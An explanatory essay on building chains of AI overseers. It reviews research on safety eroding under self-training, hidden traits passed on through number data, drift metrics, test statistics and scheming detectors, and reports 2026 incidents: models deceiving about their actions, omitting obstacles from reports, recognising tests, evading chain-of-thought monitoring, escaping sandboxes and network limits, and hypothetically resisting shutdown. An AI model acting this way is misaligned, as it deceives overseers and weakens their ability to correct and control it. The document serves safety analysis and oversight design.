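The simulated user had instructions to accept refusals, and at first even praised them. The models did not get worse at maths or following instructions, so a developer tracking only those skills would have noticed nothing wrong.

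Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the cue slightly changes which words the model is likely to begin with, and that each round enlarges the change. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and they found the largest shifts there. Their control cue, "Do not help with my request", reinforced refusals and didn't make the models less safe, which fits this explanation.

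The effect was generally stronger in larger models. Among six versions of Qwen3, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became less willing to comply with unsafe requests. Compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, with 32 billion parameters, and by about the same amount, 66 points, in the 14-billion version. The researchers think larger models respond more strongly to cues, so the training has more to amplify. If the effect keeps growing with size, the later links of a chain would be more vulnerable than the earlier ones.

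These figures show how bad the problem can get, but are less informative about how often it would arise by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported each model's results from the point in training when it complied most on a separate set of questions, leaving out models whose answers had become nonsense. Harmless requests chosen at random didn't cause the problem, so the researchers had to search for ones that did, using a model that had already become unsafe.

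This experiment is closer to a test of values than the translation chains are, because refusing to help someone build a weapon is part of what developers mean by a safe model. But a model can stop refusing without gaining any goal of its own, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the models were scheming.

The chain also had no overseer. Anyone who had tested the models on unsafe requests between rounds would have seen the refusals disappear and could have stopped the chain. The result is therefore an example of a negative *c* in an uncorrected chain. Each round also trained the previous round's model further, as in the preference training that strengthened traits in Roe and colleagues' study. Together, the two studies suggest that developers should be most careful when they keep training the same model on its own judgements.

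### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Developers who know that a base AI has a fault could try to remove every trace of it from the data they use to train the successor. *Subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, shows why this may not work. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
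2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. They train a student model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended this to ten generations. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls. Each copy produced number lists for a fresh copy of the original model, which produced lists for the next. They counted answers that mentioned owls and measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the teachers'.

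| | Teacher | First student | Tenth student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Internal shift, compared with the teacher's | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |
| Prediction if each link preserves 95% | 100% | 95% | 60% |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so 21.1% is still substantial. The internal shift ends up close to the prediction only by coincidence, because the first link lost far more than 5% and the later links lost less and less. Between the fifth and tenth students, each link preserved about 93% of the owl answers and 98.5% of the internal shift.

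A developer who assumed every link would behave like the first would expect about 0.3% of answers to mention owls after ten links (0.556¹⁰). The real figure was about seventy times higher. Vo and colleagues estimate that, if the pattern continued, 45% of the internal shift would remain after a hundred generations, whereas less than 1% would remain if each generation kept a constant 95%. They can't tell from ten generations whether the preference would ever disappear completely.

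Whether slow decay is good depends on the trait. A hidden fault that lasts for ten links is alarming, but an overseer that showed honesty in only 21% of its answers would be useless.

The preference could also persist without showing in a model's answers. These models normally run with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that tells them who they are. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but the internal shift remained. Adding the same shift to an untouched copy of the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. All three students would therefore have passed a behavioural test run without the system prompt.

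But the three chains weren't typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable number lists. Eight teachers trained the same way all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher wrote mostly words when asked for numbers, so its students had little to learn from and didn't pick up the preference.

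#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is largely a by-product of LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts a small add-on to a model instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without a system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 9%.

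In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect even when they trained the whole model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation. They also found it between models that differed in starting values, training data, size or design, although earlier work had suggested that teacher and student needed to start out the same.

The effect was much weaker when teacher and student had started as different models. Among students whose preference rose above that of every comparison model, the typical increase was 35 percentage points when the two had started as the same model, 2.5 points when their designs differed, and less than 1 point when they shared a design but differed in starting values and order of training data. Tang and colleagues used models far smaller than any plausible overseer, and longer training tended to damage the students' command of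 language.

Developers could therefore reduce hidden inheritance by building a successor from a different family of models. The successor might also miss out on some good preferences, since these may be passed on in the same way as unwanted ones.

Inspecting the data more closely may not help much. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers, matching only how often each number appeared in the originals. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in their smallest models, though only 5–36% in some larger ones. No single list contained anything suspicious, because the signal was in how common each number was across thousands of lists.

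People might not know which trait to look for. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's preference can also strengthen related preferences in the student, so a test for the teacher's own trait may miss what was passed on. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways to prevent subliminal learning require people to know the trait in advance. These methods are poorly suited to a chain, because the most dangerous fault in a base AI is one that nobody has found.

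Most of these experiments involved a very simple preference, a liking for an animal. They show that training data can pass on traits people can't see in it, but not that it would pass on a complicated disposition, such as a plan to deceive overseers.

### Passing the same test every time

In November 2025, Joshua Clymer, Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal named the worry about fixed tests the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that if developers' measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable, an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if the developers select for apparent alignment each time.

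An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that one in ten candidates for each link has learned to tell testers what they want to hear, and that every later AI in the chain inherits this fault. If the test catches half of the faulty candidates, the chance that the chain has the fault after ten links is about 42%. If the test doesn't detect the fault, the chance is 65%. If the fault makes a candidate twice as likely to pass, the chance is 87%.

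In the last case, choosing successors by testing makes the chain worse than choosing them at random would. The developer would also see only passing results, because every AI in the chain had to pass to join it.

Testing a single step can also favour the wrong AI for a long chain. In one task that Perez and colleagues studied, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

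Roe and colleagues suggest that repeated selection might strengthen two faults. Users may prefer agreeable answers, which would reward flattery, and developers who reward cautious answers may also reward sandbagging. Similarly, *The Alignment Game* (2025), a theoretical study of models that learn from repeatedly filtered output, finds that small differences between the preferences of a model's owner and those of the public can change how the model develops in the long run.

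The hypothesis is most convincing when the test never changes. In the example, if the developer found a way to detect the fault after five links had been added, they could discard the affected AIs and go back to an earlier one. Drift isn't inevitable if people improve their tests faster than new faults get past the old ones, but that may be hard once the AIs are much more capable than people.

### Where the comparison with telephone fails

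An AI can question a message that makes no sense, whereas players in a game of telephone have to pass on whatever they hear. For example, a competent overseer that read about a small car receiving compensation for causing an explosion might ask what had really happened. This works best on errors that make a message absurd. It does little about plausible errors, such as changing "we found no sabotage" to "there was no sabotage".

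The players also can't go back to the first player, whereas developers can keep the base AI, its instructions and its test results, and compare later AIs with them. An AI in the chain could also consult these records instead of copying only from its predecessor, but it would still have to interpret them. Pope warns of *semantic drift*, in which repeated training changes what a model's words mean. If later AIs use "harmful" more narrowly than the base AI did, they can quote its instructions exactly and still not follow them.

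Copying the original perfectly might not be enough either. In the game, the last player has the same job as the first, but each AI in a chain is more capable than the one before and meets situations earlier ones never faced. A base AI that reviews software may have no settled view on whether an AI should be allowed to redesign its own training. Its successors have to work out the answer, and people may find it hard to tell whether their answer is drift or a reasonable extension of the old values.

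The most serious difference is that an AI can distort the message on purpose. A random process that preserves 95% of a safety report will usually leave most of the important findings intact, but a scheming AI could preserve 99% and remove the one finding that would have stopped its successor's release. It could also pass on its own goals carefully, so they might fade more slowly than the owl preference did, or not at all. Developers therefore can't use measurements of accidental drift to estimate how much a scheming AI would distort the message.

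## Catching degradation and deciding when to stop or restart

Accidental drift is easier to catch than sabotage because nobody is hiding it, but developers will miss it if they compare each AI only with its predecessor. Suppose they measure how often each AI admits its mistakes, and investigate whenever the figure falls by more than three percentage points. If it falls by two points at every link, it will go from 96% to 76% over ten links without prompting an investigation. If they compare each AI with the base AI instead, they will investigate after two links.

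The base AI is a natural reference point for detecting degradation, but its successors are meant to differ from it in some ways, so developers need to compare traits that shouldn't change as AIs become more capable. A successor may find ten times as many bugs as the base AI did, but it should be just as willing to report a bug that it caused.

### Measuring drift from the first version

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built a system that measures drift from a fixed starting point. They gave 189 tasks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After each answer, the system pointed out faults and asked the model to try again, up to 20 times. It compared each new answer with the first, so that small changes would add up.

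The measure, called the Goal Drift Index, combines four scores, each scaled from 0 (no change) to 1:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The meaning score is the distance between two answers after the model has turned each into a list of numbers. The distribution score measures how far recent answers as a group have moved from the original ones. The structure score covers features such as length and layout, and the vocabulary score covers how often each word appears. An answer that scores 0.2 for meaning, 0.3 for distribution, 0.6 for structure and 0.5 for vocabulary has an index of about 0.35.

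The system stops when the index passes 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold to match human judgements about which answers had drifted, using a trial of 18 tasks (or six, according to another passage). The system also stops if the answers stop improving, if they seem likely to get worse again, or if an answer breaks all the rules set for the task. Here are the results:

| Type of task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Broken rules |
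|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Answering truthfully | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The index was poor at separating harmless changes from harmful ones. All 170 broken rules came from the truthfulness tasks, and in 91 of them the model had made something up. Yet average drift on these tasks was only slightly higher than on the others, and well below the threshold. Developers who watched only the average index would have seen little wrong, but the separate checks for broken rules found the problem.

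This is expected, because the index measures how different two answers look. It counts a model as having drifted if the model corrects a wrong answer or switches to bullet points, but it would show almost no drift in an overseer that removed one damaging sentence from a long report. Developers could use the index to notice that something had changed and that they should look into it, but not to tell whether an AI's values had changed.

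The experiment also changed only the model's instructions, not the model, so it was more like passing a text along a chain than training a successor. Sahoo and colleagues expect that a model without their safeguards would drift more, but they didn't test one. They also give two very different figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the answers settled within the limit, so their results need independent checking.

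They suggest a useful measure for deciding when to stop, which is the latest gain in quality divided by the latest increase in drift. In their tests, the first two or three rounds improved quality with little drift, and later rounds added more drift for each gain, so they suggest stopping after five to seven rounds. Developers would have to look at both numbers and not just the ratio, because a negative ratio is meant as a warning but also appears when quality rises and drift falls, which is the best possible result.

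Comparing later models with the first one can't reveal a fault that the first one already had. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first model is misaligned, their index only measures how far later versions have moved from a bad starting point. A chain that faithfully copied a scheming base AI would score very well. Developers therefore also need a reference point that doesn't come from the base AI, such as a set of cases that people wrote and judged before the chain began.

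### Tests that no AI in the chain has seen

If an AI has trained on a test, its score may show only that it memorized the answers. An earlier AI in the chain that has seen the questions could also accidentally pass on the answers in training data it writes for its successors. Developers therefore have to keep the test away from every AI in the chain, including any that help run the tests.

A hidden test also becomes less reliable if developers keep changing a successor until it passes. They need several sets of questions, including at least one that they use only for the final decision and then replace.

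Developers can build new tests from failures that the old ones missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This procedure is sensible, but OpenAI could build the new tests only because someone had noticed the failures.

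### What 300 clean tests can establish

Suppose an overseer makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without one is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% when *n* is 299. If an overseer passes about 300 tests without a mistake, developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. This means that an overseer with a failure rate of 1% or more would do this well less than 5% of the time. (It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on what developers had reason to believe beforehand.)

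The number of tests grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls, or if the overseer makes even one mistake:

| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A failure rate of 1% isn't low enough for a long chain. Suppose the chain has ten links, and at each one an overseer makes a single decision about whether to approve its successor. If each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong decision is:

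1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

To keep this figure below 1%, each overseer's failure rate would have to be about 0.1%. Developers would then need about 3,000 clean tests at each link, or 30,000 in all. They can't reuse the results from one link at the next, because the next overseer is a different AI.

Confidence also declines as the chain gets longer. If ten overseers have each passed 300 tests, each result has up to a 5% chance of being misleading, so there could be a 40% chance that at least one overseer has a failure rate above 1%. Developers who want 95% confidence in all ten together need each overseer to pass about 530 tests without a failure.

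These figures assume that the tests resemble the overseer's real work and that the overseer behaves the same way in both. If an AI recognises 40% of its tests and always behaves well in those, 300 clean tests are only as informative as 180, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on how often it fails elsewhere. The problem may be growing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

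### Regular reviews and saved versions

Sahoo and colleagues recommend that people review the records every 10 to 20 rounds. That would often be too late even in their own experiment, which had at most 20 rounds. On the 16 tasks where the model's answers never settled, drift passed the threshold after 4.5 rounds on average. A chain where each link produces a more capable AI might have only ten links, so people should review every link and also step in whenever an automatic check raises an alarm.

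Reviewers need evidence that hasn't passed through the overseers they are reviewing. Developers can give them the original test results and a random sample of complete records. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends storing records of AI agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that an agent can't hide what it did.

The reviewers' standards may also drift. After seeing many slightly flattering AIs, they may stop noticing flattery. Developers could occasionally have them judge an old case again, without telling them the original verdict, and compare the two verdicts.

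Developers can return to a saved copy of an earlier AI when a review finds a problem. The last copy that passed may also be faulty, because the tests it passed missed the fault. If developers find a fault in the seventh AI, they should run the test that revealed it on all the earlier ones. If the fault first appears in the fifth, the fourth looks safe, but it may carry the fault in a form that doesn't yet show in its behaviour, as some models carried a hidden liking for owls. Going back to the second or third would take more work but would be safer.

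Restoring an old version also doesn't undo what the later ones did. A faulty overseer may have approved code, written tests or labelled training data that other AIs now use. Developers would have to find all of this work and check or discard it, which they can do only if they kept a record of which AI did what.

### Armstrong's rules for a failed chain

Armstrong expected chains to fail and planned for it. The Alignment Forum lists his rules:

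| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| An AI at any level says that it is untrustworthy, or something else says so | Gather diagnostic information, then start again from scratch |
| The chain passes its checks but acts in an untrustworthy way | Start again from scratch |
| The chain refuses to let people shut it down, and can stop them | Try to negotiate, and hope for the best |
| The chain keeps failing, or an AI claims that the chain is slowing it down too much | Accept the limits on progress, or accept an untrustworthy AI |
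| The chain breaks and nobody can see it | "we're probably doomed" |

The first rule is very cautious, since a single accusation is enough to end the chain. If a chain has 20 AIs and each has a 2% chance of being wrongly accused, people will have to restart a good chain about a third of the time. A scheming AI could also accuse an honest overseer to get rid of it. Developers could respond to an accusation by pausing the chain and investigating, and restart only if they couldn't rule out that the accusation was true.

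Starting from scratch is more thorough than returning to a saved copy, because it also removes faults that go back to the base AI. But if developers repeat exactly what they did before, they are likely to get the same faults. So they need diagnostic information, and before they try again they should be able to say what they changed and why it should help.

People can still give orders under the first two rules, but under the third they have already lost control, so developers can't use it as a safeguard. Its main lesson is that developers should test whether they can shut an AI down before they depend on being able to.

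Under the fourth rule, people can either stop or take a serious risk. In his 2008 summary, Armstrong claimed that his procedure would not fail catastrophically if the top AI was less intelligent than he hoped. That is true if people accept the limit, but not if they lose patience and trust an AI that has repeatedly failed its checks.

People can't act under the last rule because nobody knows that the chain has broken. Reference points, hidden tests and human reviews are all meant to make this case less likely. Whenever they reveal a fault, a different row of the table applies, in which people still have a choice.

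### Training away a warning sign

If a detector finds signs that an AI is planning to behave well now and disobey later, developers could train the AI until the signs disappear, but this might only teach it to hide them. One commenter on Clymer's plan for a chain of simulated researchers said that all such plans seemed to fail at this point. They expected the first three-month simulation to be scheming, and thought that training against the evidence would mainly make it a better schemer. In this view, the natural response to finding such signs is to stop.

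Clymer proposed using two detectors for scheming. Developers would train the AI against detector B, then use detector A to check whether the scheming was gone. If the AI had only learned to fool B, they would look for better detectors or for ways to train against them without encouraging the AI to fool them. He also suggested looking for kinds of training that don't produce scheming, such as teaching models early to accept correction.

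The commenter asked how anyone could make progress this way, since developers would mostly not know whether they had removed the scheming or just the signal. Clymer agreed that the work would be tricky and require some paranoia, but he thought developers could still learn from experiments. He was unsure how often scheming would arise and how hard it would be to prevent. The commenter thought the problem was nearly all of alignment and found it strange that the original plan said so little about it.

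Whether two detectors help depends on how different they are. Suppose training against detector B has a 50% chance of removing the scheming and a 50% chance of hiding it from B. If A looks for something quite different, it might still catch 80% of the hidden schemers. An AI that neither detector flags would then be scheming with probability:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If A relies on nearly the same signal as B and catches only 10% of the hidden schemers, the figure is 47%, hardly better than before the test. (This assumes that A never gives a false alarm.)

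Detector A is also useful only while developers keep it out of training. If A raises an alarm and they adjust the AI until the alarm stops, they have trained against A as well, even if they never use its output directly. Clymer's method therefore uses up detectors, and developers would need a supply of new ones that work in different ways. They could first test the method on models they had deliberately trained to scheme, where they would know whether the scheming remained.

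OpenAI's training guidelines follow part of this reasoning. The company says the automated graders that reward a model shouldn't see its chain of thought, so that the model doesn't learn to hide incriminating reasoning. This keeps one detector, chain-of-thought monitoring, largely out of training. However, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests, so leaving a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

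Another commenter proposed a more drastic response. Developers would stop training and using the AI, and quarantine it for earlier AIs to study. The earlier AIs would try to find the parts responsible for the deceptive reasoning and remove them without damaging the rest. If the AI couldn't do its job without those parts, developers would abandon the job. Otherwise they would restart the chain using what they had learned. Nobody yet knows how to remove such parts reliably from a leading model, but developers can already stop and quarantine an AI. Stopping and keeping the evidence is the better choice for a base AI, because any scheming that training had merely hidden could spread to the whole chain.

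### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI gave several examples of what makes a developer stop and what it wants to know before continuing. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

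OpenAI also set rules for stopping individual runs. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by November OpenAI could cut off an AI's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. So under the August rules, most of the delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

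On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got round the company's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October.

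These repairs made it harder for an AI to escape, but they don't show that the next AI will be less inclined to try. The repairs themselves are also in some doubt. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified this.

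OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to return to the underlying model and train it again. This resembles going back to a saved version, and it will work best if the fault came from the later training.

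This change was large enough for the company to catch by comparing a model with its predecessor. Two months later, OpenAI released a model with a smaller change. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. One change of this size may be acceptable, but several in a row would add up to a drift that can be detected only by comparing each model with a fixed reference point.

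On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, organised arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI called safety cases a goal to work towards and admitted that it would be hard to match those industries' rigour for AI.

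The guidelines include limits on how far a model can recognise tests before work must stop, the ability to return to earlier versions, and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They also ask for written dissents that imagine how the project could go wrong. They don't cover how a company uses or releases a model after this training. Mowshowitz thinks they would be a big improvement, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if the safeguards blocked it or the AI gave up. That seems right for a chain of overseers, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the AI's intentions that developers might not get again.

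OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI was still introducing safety cases and expected them to slow its releases. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements for four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

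Apollo Research, another of the four, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests don't lead models to do so, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The second claim is weaker if a model recognises the tests, and the fourth if it can hide its reasoning. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they give the assessors less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees.
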